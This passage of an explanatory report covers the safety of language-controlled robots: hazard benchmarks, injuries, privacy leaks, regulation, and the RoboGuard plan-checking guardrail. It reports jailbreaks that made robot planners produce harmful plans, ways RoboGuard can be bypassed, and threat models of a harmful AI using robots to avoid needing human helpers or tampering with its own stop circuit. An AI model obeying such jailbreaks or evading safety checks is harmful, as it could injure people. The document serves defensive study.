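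OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3.5 version used here, so nobody can repeat that half of the experiment. The results show that two older models could discriminate in tasks meant for robots. They do not show how often robots discriminate against customers or patients today, which would require observing working robots.

### Do current models recognise physical danger?

Even a robot that treats everyone equally can injure someone, for example by scalding them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests based partly on records of real injuries. About 100 US hospitals add roughly 500,000 of these records to a national database each year. In one record, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

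The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, used AI models to turn such records into written scenarios and short videos. Human raters supplied the correct answers. In another test, inspired by industrial safety standards, the researchers gave a model a rule about a robot's body, such as a maximum weight, and asked it to point to objects the robot could safely handle.

| Question | Test material | Result, September 2025 |
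|---|---|---|
| What injury is most likely? | 319 written scenarios | Three leading models averaged 92.3% |
| Is this action safe? | The same scenarios | Top score 74% |
| What injury is most likely? | 287 videos | Accuracy 27% lower than in text for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% lower for GPT-5 |
| When was the last chance to step in? | The same videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
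| Which objects can this robot safely handle? | 164 images | Models broke the rule in 38.6–75% of cases |

The models did well on general knowledge of accidents but worse when they had to judge an action, follow a moving scene or account for a particular robot's limits, all of which a household robot has to do. A half-second delay is also more serious in a robot than in a chatbot, since a humanoid walking at 2 metres a second covers a metre in that time. Smaller, faster models, which suit robots better, generally scored lower than large ones.

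Google made both the software that generated the videos and the model that did best at timing, which may have helped that model. The company also found that, after training on only 200 examples, one of its robotics models broke fewer of the rules than any leading model in the comparison.

In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied accidents that a robot itself might cause. They showed models 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household hazards. The models often overlooked the object that mattered, misjudged when the danger arose and struggled to predict how one event would lead to another. Every video contained a hazard, so a model that always answered "danger" would have detected them all. Pu and colleagues therefore also scored whether each warning came in time to act on it.

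Even a good accident detector may make a robot hard to use. *WAtcher* (November 2026) tested whether models could tell if a robot's next second of movement would cause an accident. The best of ten general-purpose models reached 73.0% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on dangerous and safe movements), compared with 50% for guessing. When a knife and a hand were both in view, the models reacted to the knife rather than to where the hand was.

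A detector trained for the job averaged 94.2%. One version caught 94 of 100 dangerous movements and raised false alarms on 10 of 200 safe ones. Suppose it had the same error rates in a home where one movement in 1,000 was dangerous. The chance that any given alarm was genuine would be

$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.001}{0.94 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.8\%$$

The robot would stop about 54 times for each real danger it caught, and many owners would switch the detector off. The detector may raise fewer false alarms in real homes than it did in the test, because researchers tend to choose difficult examples.

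Models have improved quickly in 2026, at least on their makers' tests. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, reported that Google's new planning model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, listed the scores from Google's chart:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Notices people within a metre |
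|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Three months earlier, Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, had called the model in the first row Google's safest robotics model. That claim compares it with Google's older models and does not establish whether it is safe enough to work beside a child. The newer model still made a mistake about nearby people in roughly one case in 14.

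Google evidently agrees that the scores are too low for some jobs. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the new model's official documentation, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. Elder care, which embodied AI already does, can easily count as healthcare.

### Injuries and lawsuits

The longest official records of people hurt by robots concern workplaces. Larry Layne, a US government researcher, searched national records of deaths at work from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 that involved robots. Of these deaths, 83% involved stationary robots. Such robots typically repeat programmed motions, so although these deaths are good evidence that a strong robot arm can kill, we can learn little from them about an AI model's judgement.

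One of the best-known recent lawsuits also concerns an older kind of machine. A technician is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker FANUC over a 2023 accident at Tesla's California factory. In his complaint, which news organisations reported on in September 2025, he alleges that an industrial arm struck him and knocked him unconscious while a colleague was taking it apart.

A lawsuit against Figure, the Californian humanoid maker, is more relevant because its robots do respond to spoken requests. In November 2025 CNBC reported that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, had sued it in federal court. Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. By his account, one malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said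 it had dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit is about his dismissal, not an injury. If his account is accurate, the robot's strength is a hazard whatever caused the malfunction.

Harm from automated cars is the best documented. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and they investigate some themselves. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi, again an embodied AI system without language control, struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The federal road-safety agency opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the collision.

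There is no reliable count of injuries caused by language-controlled robots. US employers must report deaths and the most serious injuries at work, but those rules do not cover accidents in a family's home. The hospital database behind ASIMOV-2.0 covers homes, but it sorts injuries by consumer product, not by what was controlling the product. If a robot spilled tea on a toddler, the record might list only hot water. Jindal and colleagues built their tests from injuries that did not involve robots, citing the scarcity of robot accident reports as one reason.

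An injury count is hard to interpret without knowing how many robots were in use and, especially, how many hours they spent near people. Ten burns in a year would be alarming from 100 robots but reassuring from ten million. Makers know how many hours their robots spend near people, but few publish the figures.

### What a household robot records

Loss of privacy is the everyday harm with the clearest evidence. A household robot carries cameras into every room it cleans, and its owner cannot cover them because the robot needs them to work. While doing chores, it can record faces, medicines, letters left on a table and the layout of the home. If it takes spoken instructions, its microphone may also pick up private conversations. Several weeks of recordings could reveal when people sleep and when the house is empty.

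In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation into pictures that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum took in 2020. One showed a woman sitting on a toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label images so that software can learn to recognise objects. Workers in Venezuela shared some of them in private groups on social media. iRobot said that the people in the test had agreed in writing to be recorded, and that the robots were labelled as recording.

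Those vacuums took no spoken instructions, and their pictures leaked through the normal process of improving the product. Nobody hacked them, whereas researchers later reached Shark and DJI models through the makers' servers. A language-controlled robot can add to the risk because its planner may run in a data centre and need a steady supply of images. According to Utomo, the version of Google's planner that handles live video accepts one image a second. At that rate, a robot doing two hours of housework would send 7,200 pictures of the home to a server.

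Utomo reports that Google's terms require people whom the cameras could identify to be told and to consent before they come near the robot, and that Google also asks for faces to be blurred. A flatmate can consent in advance, but a plumber or a child's friend may be on camera before anyone thinks to ask. On the free version of the service, Google uses what customers send to improve its products.

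### Frequent small harms and a rare large one

The evidence for everyday harm is more direct than the evidence for catastrophe, but it is incomplete. Robots have leaked private pictures, hit pedestrians and injured workers, though much of that evidence comes from robots without language control. The findings about discrimination and missed hazards come mainly from tests of models, so those harms are still partly a prediction. The prediction needs few further assumptions, since a robot whose model misses a hand beside a knife could injure someone the first time it meets that situation.

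The risk of catastrophe is inferred from separate findings about reach, physical danger and models' compliance. Nobody has seen a real attack that combines all three, and any estimate of how likely one is depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

No language-controlled robot is known to have caused mass casualties, but this is weak evidence of safety, partly because there have been few chances for it to happen. If 10,000 robots worked for a year without one serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about three serious injuries per 10,000 robots a year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million robots would seriously injure about 300 people a year.

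The reassurance is even weaker for an attack on a whole fleet, because 10,000 robots that share one update service provide only one fleet's worth of experience. Let $q$ be the chance that a given fleet suffers such an attack in a year. If ten fleets have each operated for two years, the chance of seeing no attack is

$$(1-q)^{20}$$

If every fleet had a 5% chance of a disaster each year ($q$ = 5%), the chance of a clean record would still be 36%, so a clean record would be unsurprising. It would rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of $q$ above about 14%.

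The small size of today's fleets also limits the harm an attack could have done. On the earlier illustrative values, even an attack that reached every humanoid shipped in 2025 would have caused only six or seven deaths. A clean record from those years could therefore mean either that the robots were well protected or that they were badly protected but too few to cause a catastrophe.

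## Why do some researchers call for action now, and do existing rules answer them?

Most researchers who want action now argue that robots are spreading faster than the rules and safety methods meant for them, and that governments and engineers will need years to catch up. They do not claim that a robot catastrophe is close. Their case rests less on today's robots than on a forecast and on doubt that companies will protect people without outside pressure.

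### Four kinds of risk and the widest gaps

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, made the best-known version of the case at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The paper appeared in a track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report an experiment. It sorts the risks of embodied AI into four groups:

- **Physical:** deliberate attacks and accidents.
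- **Informational:** surveillance and false information.
- **Economic:** lost jobs, inequality and concentrated power.
- **Social:** discrimination, unclear liability, emotional dependence on robots and wider changes to society.

In the longer preprint, Perlo and colleagues rated how well US, UK and EU rules cover each risk. Hardly any rules deal specifically with embodied AI, so they rated the rules for three related technologies: older robots, automated vehicles and software agents. The rules for all three technologies got the worst rating for every economic risk, for emotional attachment and for large effects on society. Deliberate physical harm was at least partly covered everywhere.

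On physical safety, Perlo and colleagues want robots to pass tests before sale. A regulator can list the situations a car will meet because cars mostly stay on roads, but this is harder for a general-purpose robot, which may work in a kitchen one day and a school the next. Makers would have to publish how they trained the robot, where it is meant to work and how it scored. An autonomous limousine would face stricter tests than a toy. The robots would also carry a "black box" that records the minutes before an accident.

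(One complaint in the paper is too strong. It calls two EU rules on such records contradictory because one requires makers to keep the data for a year and the other for at least six months. A maker that keeps everything for a year complies with both.)

Perlo and colleagues also argue that a robot needs its own safeguards, because a malfunction during surgery can kill a patient. They are answering sceptics who think that making language models safe would make robots safe. A year later, Sun and colleagues provided better evidence when they found that leading models refused far less often when controlling robots than in text. Training the model may still achieve more than Perlo and colleagues allow, since a little extra training helped one of Google's robotics models respect physical limits.

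Perlo and colleagues are more sympathetic to the objection that batteries, motors and onboard computers limit what robots can do. They agree that these limits reduce the risk and give designers time, but they expect research to remove them.

### Would robots free a harmful AI from needing people?

Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, who founded the Physical AI Safety Institute in 2026, worry about something more dramatic. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

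1. An AI system that can act only through a screen has to persuade someone to do any physical work for it.
2. People can refuse, lose interest or give up.
3. A capable robot would do the work without persuasion.
4. Companies have strong financial reasons to put such robots everywhere.
5. Researchers should therefore learn to control these robots before they are common.

Häon and Stocking concede that people are still easier to use than robots. But a stronger objection is that persuasion may be a weak barrier already. If an AI system asks $k$ people for help and each agrees with probability $r$, the chance that at least one agrees is

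$$1-(1-r)^k$$

If $r$ is one in a million and a chatbot has ten million users, the chance that at least one of them would help it is 99.995%. A robot might therefore add little to what a chatbot with that many users could do.

The system would have to ask about a million people, on average, to find its first helper. If only one in 1,000 of those who refused told the police, there would be about 1,000 reports before the plan began. The need for human helpers protects the public partly because recruiting them exposes the plan. Robots would weaken that protection but not remove it, since an owner may notice that a robot has left the house, and a maker may see strange activity in its logs.

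Robots would make the most difference to plans that need many skilled helpers in one place, such as coups, because these are much harder to staff than plans that need a single gullible person.

The argument assumes that an AI system has a harmful goal of its own or that a person gives it one. The second possibility is less speculative because human attackers already exist, but these attackers can often do the physical work themselves.

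Häon and Stocking address another objection in a footnote. If AI systems that work only on computers learn to do robotics research first, safe versions of those systems could help make robots safe, and a separate research field might be unnecessary. They reply that robots may become dexterous before AI can advance robotics by itself.

That reply is weaker now than when they wrote it. They wrote in their white paper that developers do not use language models to control robots directly because the results are poor, but general-purpose language models now lead Playground's index of robot-control benchmarks. If the same models run chatbots and robots, more of the existing safety research should apply to robots. Robots still need their own tests, because Sun and colleagues were using this kind of model when they saw most refusals disappear.

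### Robots that build robots, and robots that are hard to recall

Alt and colleagues, the founders of Convergent Robotics, agree with the institute and go further. They warn that robots could eventually build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. If a population of $N_0$ robots doubles every $T$ years, then after $t$ years it has grown to

$$N(t) = N_0 \, 2^{t/T}$$

Ten doublings would turn the 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 into about 13 million. That takes a decade if the doubling time $T$ is one year, but ten months if $T$ is one month.

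Such growth would require robots to do almost all of the work. If people still had to do 10% of the labour in each robot, the same workforce could build at most ten times as many robots as it could without robot labour. Robots would have to take over mines, chip factories and motor plants as well as final assembly, but in 2026 the robots on Mercedes-Benz's lines were sorting brackets. Human-run factories could build millions of robots without self-copying, and a flaw in a shared update service would be just as dangerous in those robots. Self-copying matters mainly because people could no longer stop the growth by refusing to work in the factory.

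Alt and colleagues also point out that a robot with good hands could tamper with its own safety hardware. A sealed stop circuit inside the body would make this harder, though a second robot might be able to reach it.

Their concern about recalls applies to robots already on sale. Shutting down a fleet could mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and homes one by one. Connected robots are much easier to deal with, as SharkNinja's cloud fix showed, but a recall of offline robots depends on their owners responding. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that consumers had corrected only about 6% of the recalled products in their hands. At that rate, a recall of 10,000 offline robots would leave 9,400 uncorrected, though owners would probably respond more often for a robot that cost thousands of dollars.

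A permanent connection would solve the recall problem, but Alt and colleagues acknowledge that it endangers security and privacy. A maker could reduce the danger by building robots that accept only one command over this connection, a signed order to stop safely.

### Would companies fix unsafe robots anyway?

A company that sells dangerous robots risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it may improve without being forced to. Perlo and colleagues take this argument seriously and mention Apple, which made privacy a selling point.

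The institute accepts that the argument holds for obvious failures. If a robot fails at one task in five, customers will not want it at home, so its maker must improve it to have a product to sell. Häon and Stocking worry instead about robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm.

That distinction fits the security record. A buyer notices when a robot smashes a plate, but can't see that the maker's server accepts commands from strangers. Outsiders publicly exposed the flaws in the Shark, DJI, Yarbo and Unitree robots. All four makers then announced or released fixes, which supports the optimists. But SharkNinja was slow, and neither Spanish advisory on Ghost Robotics' robot dogs reported a solution.

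Buyers also do not bear all the harm. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot did not choose that robot and cannot punish its maker by buying another brand.

Safety measures may also reduce performance. Alt and colleagues cite IS-Bench, a test of household robot planners, in which making models reason about safety before acting made them safer but substantially less capable. A company that accepted this loss of capability could lose sales to one that did not. Alt and colleagues also point to the factories of 1830s Britain, where many workers lost hands and fingers to machines before laws addressed the danger.

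Liability could make companies bear more of the cost, if courts knew whom to hold responsible. Perlo and colleagues ask whether it should be the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the manufacturer. For cars, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible in place of the driver. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers a wider range of products, sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a maker can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a security update. An injured person still has to show that the robot was defective, which may be difficult if it did what it was told.

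The advocates' organisations gain if readers think the problem is neglected. The Physical AI Safety Institute began with a grant from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, and it asks for donations in its white paper. Alt and colleagues announced Convergent Robotics in the same post where they argued for its work.

The institute's main evidence of neglect is that companies have raised over $18.7 billion for robot models and humanoids, while dedicated safety funding, to its knowledge, "rounds to zero". This probably exaggerates the gap, because it compares companies' whole budgets with only those projects labelled as safety work. Google, for example, pays for safety tests of its robotics models from an ordinary company budget. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also funds a programme on the safety of robots that run on such models. Still, even if safety spending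 came to a few tens of millions of dollars, it would be well under 1% of $18.7 billion.

### How a distant danger can be urgent

"Urgent" describes when people need to start, and "not yet catastrophic" describes what could happen today. Let $L$ be the number of years that protection takes to prepare and $T$ the number of years until the danger arrives. Preparation has to start now if

$$L \geq T$$

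A danger six years away is therefore urgent if the rules against it take seven years, and can wait if they take one.

It is realistic to expect new rules to take seven years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before anyone had built a vision-language-action model, and its requirements for AI inside products will now apply from August 2028. Missing technical standards caused part of the delay. Caroli (2026) explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI because the standards that tell companies how to comply would not have been ready in time. ISO, the international standards body, took 14 years to replace the 2011 edition of its main standard for industrial robots.

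Nobody knows $T$, so a calculation with probabilities is more useful. Suppose that the danger has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year and that protection takes seven years. The chance that the danger arrives first is

$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 52\%$$

If governments wait two years before they start, the cumulative chance rises to 61%. With a yearly chance of 1%, the same delay raises it only from 6.8% to 8.6%. People who agree about how slowly governments act can still disagree about urgency if they expect robots to improve at different speeds.

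The best argument for waiting is that early rules may not suit later robots. A standard written for a robot with one fixed job may be useless, or even harmful, for a robot that takes any spoken request. This is a good reason to delay detailed technical rules but a poor one to delay accident reporting or a ban on shared passwords, which would help however robots develop.

A position between the two camps holds that robots pose more than an ordinary product hazard but less than a catastrophic risk. On this view, a single robot's mistake is local but immediate and hard to undo, and the danger grows with the number of robots because a fleet that shares a model can fail all at once. This explains why the problem is overlooked, since people who study global catastrophes find it too small and product-safety officials find it too speculative.

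Whether the label "neither" is accurate can depend on the size of the fleet, because a failure that kills fewer people than a stated threshold with 500 robots could exceed it with 500,000. Collisions also remain a problem. Robots were still walking into bins in 2026, and a Waymo car hit a child. Supporters of this view tend to treat collisions as solved and conclude that only the model's decisions still need work. But they are right that most safety methods limit force and speed, and that these limits can't determine whether an action is right. For example, chest compressions can break ribs while saving someone's life.

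### What the rules cover in December 2026

A rule can protect people from an outsider who takes over a robot, an authorised user who gives it a harmful order, or a robot that collides with someone by accident. The table shows how far each of the main rules protects against each of these dangers.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Remote takeover | Harmful order from an authorised user | Collisions |
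|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting began in September 2026; most duties start on 11 December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI requirements for machinery | Due by 2 August 2028 | Probably | Unclear | If the AI affects safety |
| ISO 10218:2025 for industrial robots | Published; voluntary | Partly | No | Yes |
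| ISO standard for humanoids | Announced in 2025 | Not settled | Not settled | Very likely |
| US restrictions on foreign-made robots | In force for new models since July 2026 | Only by limiting who can sell | No | No |
| US consumer product recalls | In force | After a defect comes to light | Rarely | After a defect comes to light |

#### The Machinery Regulation

The broadest of these is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 law and applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must assess a machine's risks before they sell it, and some types need an independent check. According to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, corrupted communications and remote connections must not create a dangerous situation. The regulation also requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties.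 A maker whose mower accepts commands from anyone with a shared password would struggle to meet that requirement.

The rule closest to covering harmful orders, quoted by Perlo and colleagues, forbids a machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This works well for a welding arm, but a maker could define a household robot's task as "housework" and its space as "the home". A robot that carried a knife towards someone in the kitchen might then be within both limits. The regulation also requires designers to consider foreseeable misuse, meaning predictable human behaviour such as reaching into a machine to clear a jam. It is doubtful whether this includes deliberately ordering a robot to hurt someone.

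The regulation excludes many household appliances because other EU product laws cover them. It generally applies to mowers but not to robot vacuums. Since August 2025, separate EU rules for radio equipment have required internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data. Those rules are directly relevant to cameras on robot vacuums but barely address physical injury.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

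The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of almost all connected products. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if a malicious person has used it, so the duty does not apply when researchers find a flaw and test it only on their own robots, as they did in most of the cases since 2024.

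The stronger duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, fix new flaws without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years. These duties would have covered most of the failures in Unitree's, SharkNinja's and Yarbo's systems. They generally will not apply to robots sold before that date unless the maker substantially changes them, and robots made only for armed forces will be exempt.

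The act does not cover what an authorised user tells a robot to do, and even a perfectly secure robot can obey a jailbreak from its owner.

The UK acted earlier on one point, banning universal default passwords on connected consumer products from April 2024. Using such passwords is close to the mistake that exposed Yarbo's customers.

#### The AI Act after July 2026

Alt and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act treats most advanced physical AI as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. For machinery, this is now only indirectly true, because the EU amended the act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Machinery is no longer under the act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, according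 to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Trade Union Confederation objects that workers have no equivalent protection in the meantime. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, it describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record that would explain why. The complaint is fair, but the AI Act's rules for products were never due before August 2027, so the change delays them by about a year if the Commission keeps to its deadline. The Machinery Regulation will still cover some AI behaviour before then, because it already requires a machine whose behaviour changes after sale to stay within the limits its maker assessed. It lacks the AI Act's detailed duties on training data and human oversight.

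Makers cannot wait for the new requirements. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises that until official EU standards appear, makers must assess risks against current technical standards and take account of the state of science. A maker that ignored two years of published research on jailbreaks might struggle to claim that a jailbreak was unforeseeable.

The amended act also narrows the definition of a "safety component", the kind of AI that can trigger the high-risk rules. According to A&O Shearman, an AI system counts if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only adds convenience. A language model that decides where a heavy robot walks should count, since a mistake could injure someone. But if the model follows a harmful order perfectly, a lawyer could argue that nothing failed. The Commission could settle this by writing into the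 machinery requirements that a robot must refuse some orders, even from its owner.

#### Standards and US rules

ISO 10218:2025 covers risk assessment, force limits and stopping for industrial robots. The new edition adds cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. A related standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots. Alt and colleagues complain that existing standards mainly prevent dangerous impacts, so a robot whose work requires contact usually needs a fence around it. A fence keeps people safe in a factory, but it can't be used with a robot that helps someone out of bed.

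ISO announced plans for a humanoid standard in May 2025. Its standards usually take about three years, so this one would be finished around 2028. It is unclear from the announcement whether the standard will cover harmful instructions as well as balance, falls and collisions. Perlo and colleagues want it to include resistance to jailbreaks.

The United States has no general law that requires a robot to pass a safety test before sale. Workplace inspectors can act under broad duties to keep workers safe, and the consumer safety agency can seek a recall after a product proves dangerous. In January 2025, road-safety officials proposed a voluntary programme in which makers of automated vehicles would share details of their design and testing. Perlo and colleagues think this approach could extend to other robots, but point out that no agency is clearly responsible for those robots.

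The import restrictions of July 2026 are the strongest US measure, but they address remote takeover only by restricting robots according to their country of origin. California's SB 53 applies to the developers of the largest models and does not cover robot makers.

Chinese regulators have gone further on software updates, the channel with the widest reach. Perlo and colleagues report that in 2025 officials announced rules for the updates car makers send to automated vehicles, because updates can contain bugs or conceal defects. The rules do not cover humanoid robots.

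The law has dealt with collisions for decades and is starting to address hacking. But in Europe and the United States it barely covers harmful orders from people authorized to use the robot, which were the issue in the 2024 jailbreaks.

### A safeguard that checks the plan first

Engineers can address harmful orders without waiting for a law. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The same five researchers jailbroke the robot dog in 2024.

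An engineer first gives RoboGuard a description of what the robot can do and some general rules. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. While the robot works, a separate language model processes the rules alongside a map of nearby rooms, objects and people. It never receives the user's request, so a persuasive request cannot mislead it directly.

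This second model turns the general rules into exact ones for the place where the robot is. If the map includes a person, for example, it might write

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{person})$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not", so the robot must never drive to that person. RoboGuard joins all such rules into one formula. An ordinary program then checks the proposed plan against the formula, and the robot may carry out the plan only if every step fits. This last check uses no language model, so nobody can change its result with persuasive wording.

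Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on the Jackal, the wheeled robot from the 2024 work, with a planner that used GPT-4o. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful tasks and tried each one in three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per kind of attack.

| Test | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest jailbreak prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
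| Jailbreak adapted to RoboGuard, seeing only its inputs and outputs | Not measured | 2.5% |
| Jailbreak adapted with a full view of RoboGuard's workings | Not measured | 5.2% |
| Physical robot, 35 harmful instructions | 100% | 0% |

With this safeguard, the robot still completed all ten harmless tasks, without the loss of ability that IS-Bench found. But ten tasks is a small sample, and these involved finding objects and inspecting places. A robot that has to touch people, such as one that helps a patient stand, would be a harder test.

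The physical result is encouraging, but with no failures in only 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. If each fully informed attack had an independent 5.2% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 13 attempts. In practice, the failures may cluster around a few badly written rules, in which case most attacks would fail and a few would work reliably.

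The quality of the rules matters. In one office setting, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the second model reasoned step by step, and 12.8% when it wrote the rules without reasoning. Even with reasoning, the model can write a rule that misses its purpose. In one of the researchers' examples, the model writes that a robot must leave a doorway immediately, but its formula only requires the robot to leave eventually, a delay that could cost lives during a fire.

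RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one physical test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so there was no rule to break and the robot set off to explore. When its camera found someone, the person was added to the map, which led to a new rule, and RoboGuard blocked the collision. If the camera had missed the person, there would have been no rule to protect them. An attacker who could corrupt the map could cause the same failure deliberately.

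Some attackers can bypass RoboGuard's check. An intruder who commands the motors directly does not need an approved plan, and an owner with full control of the robot's computer can delete the rules. RoboGuard is most useful against people who can give a robot orders but cannot change its software, such as a hotel guest, a hospital visitor or an employee.

Vision-language-action models pose a more basic problem because they produce no plan that a program can read. Ravichandran and colleagues say that these models will need their own safeguards. RoboGuard could partly protect robots that combine such a model with a planner, by checking the planner's instructions before they reach the model that moves the arm. It could approve an instruction to carry a cup across the room, but it would not detect it if the arm then tipped the cup over a child.
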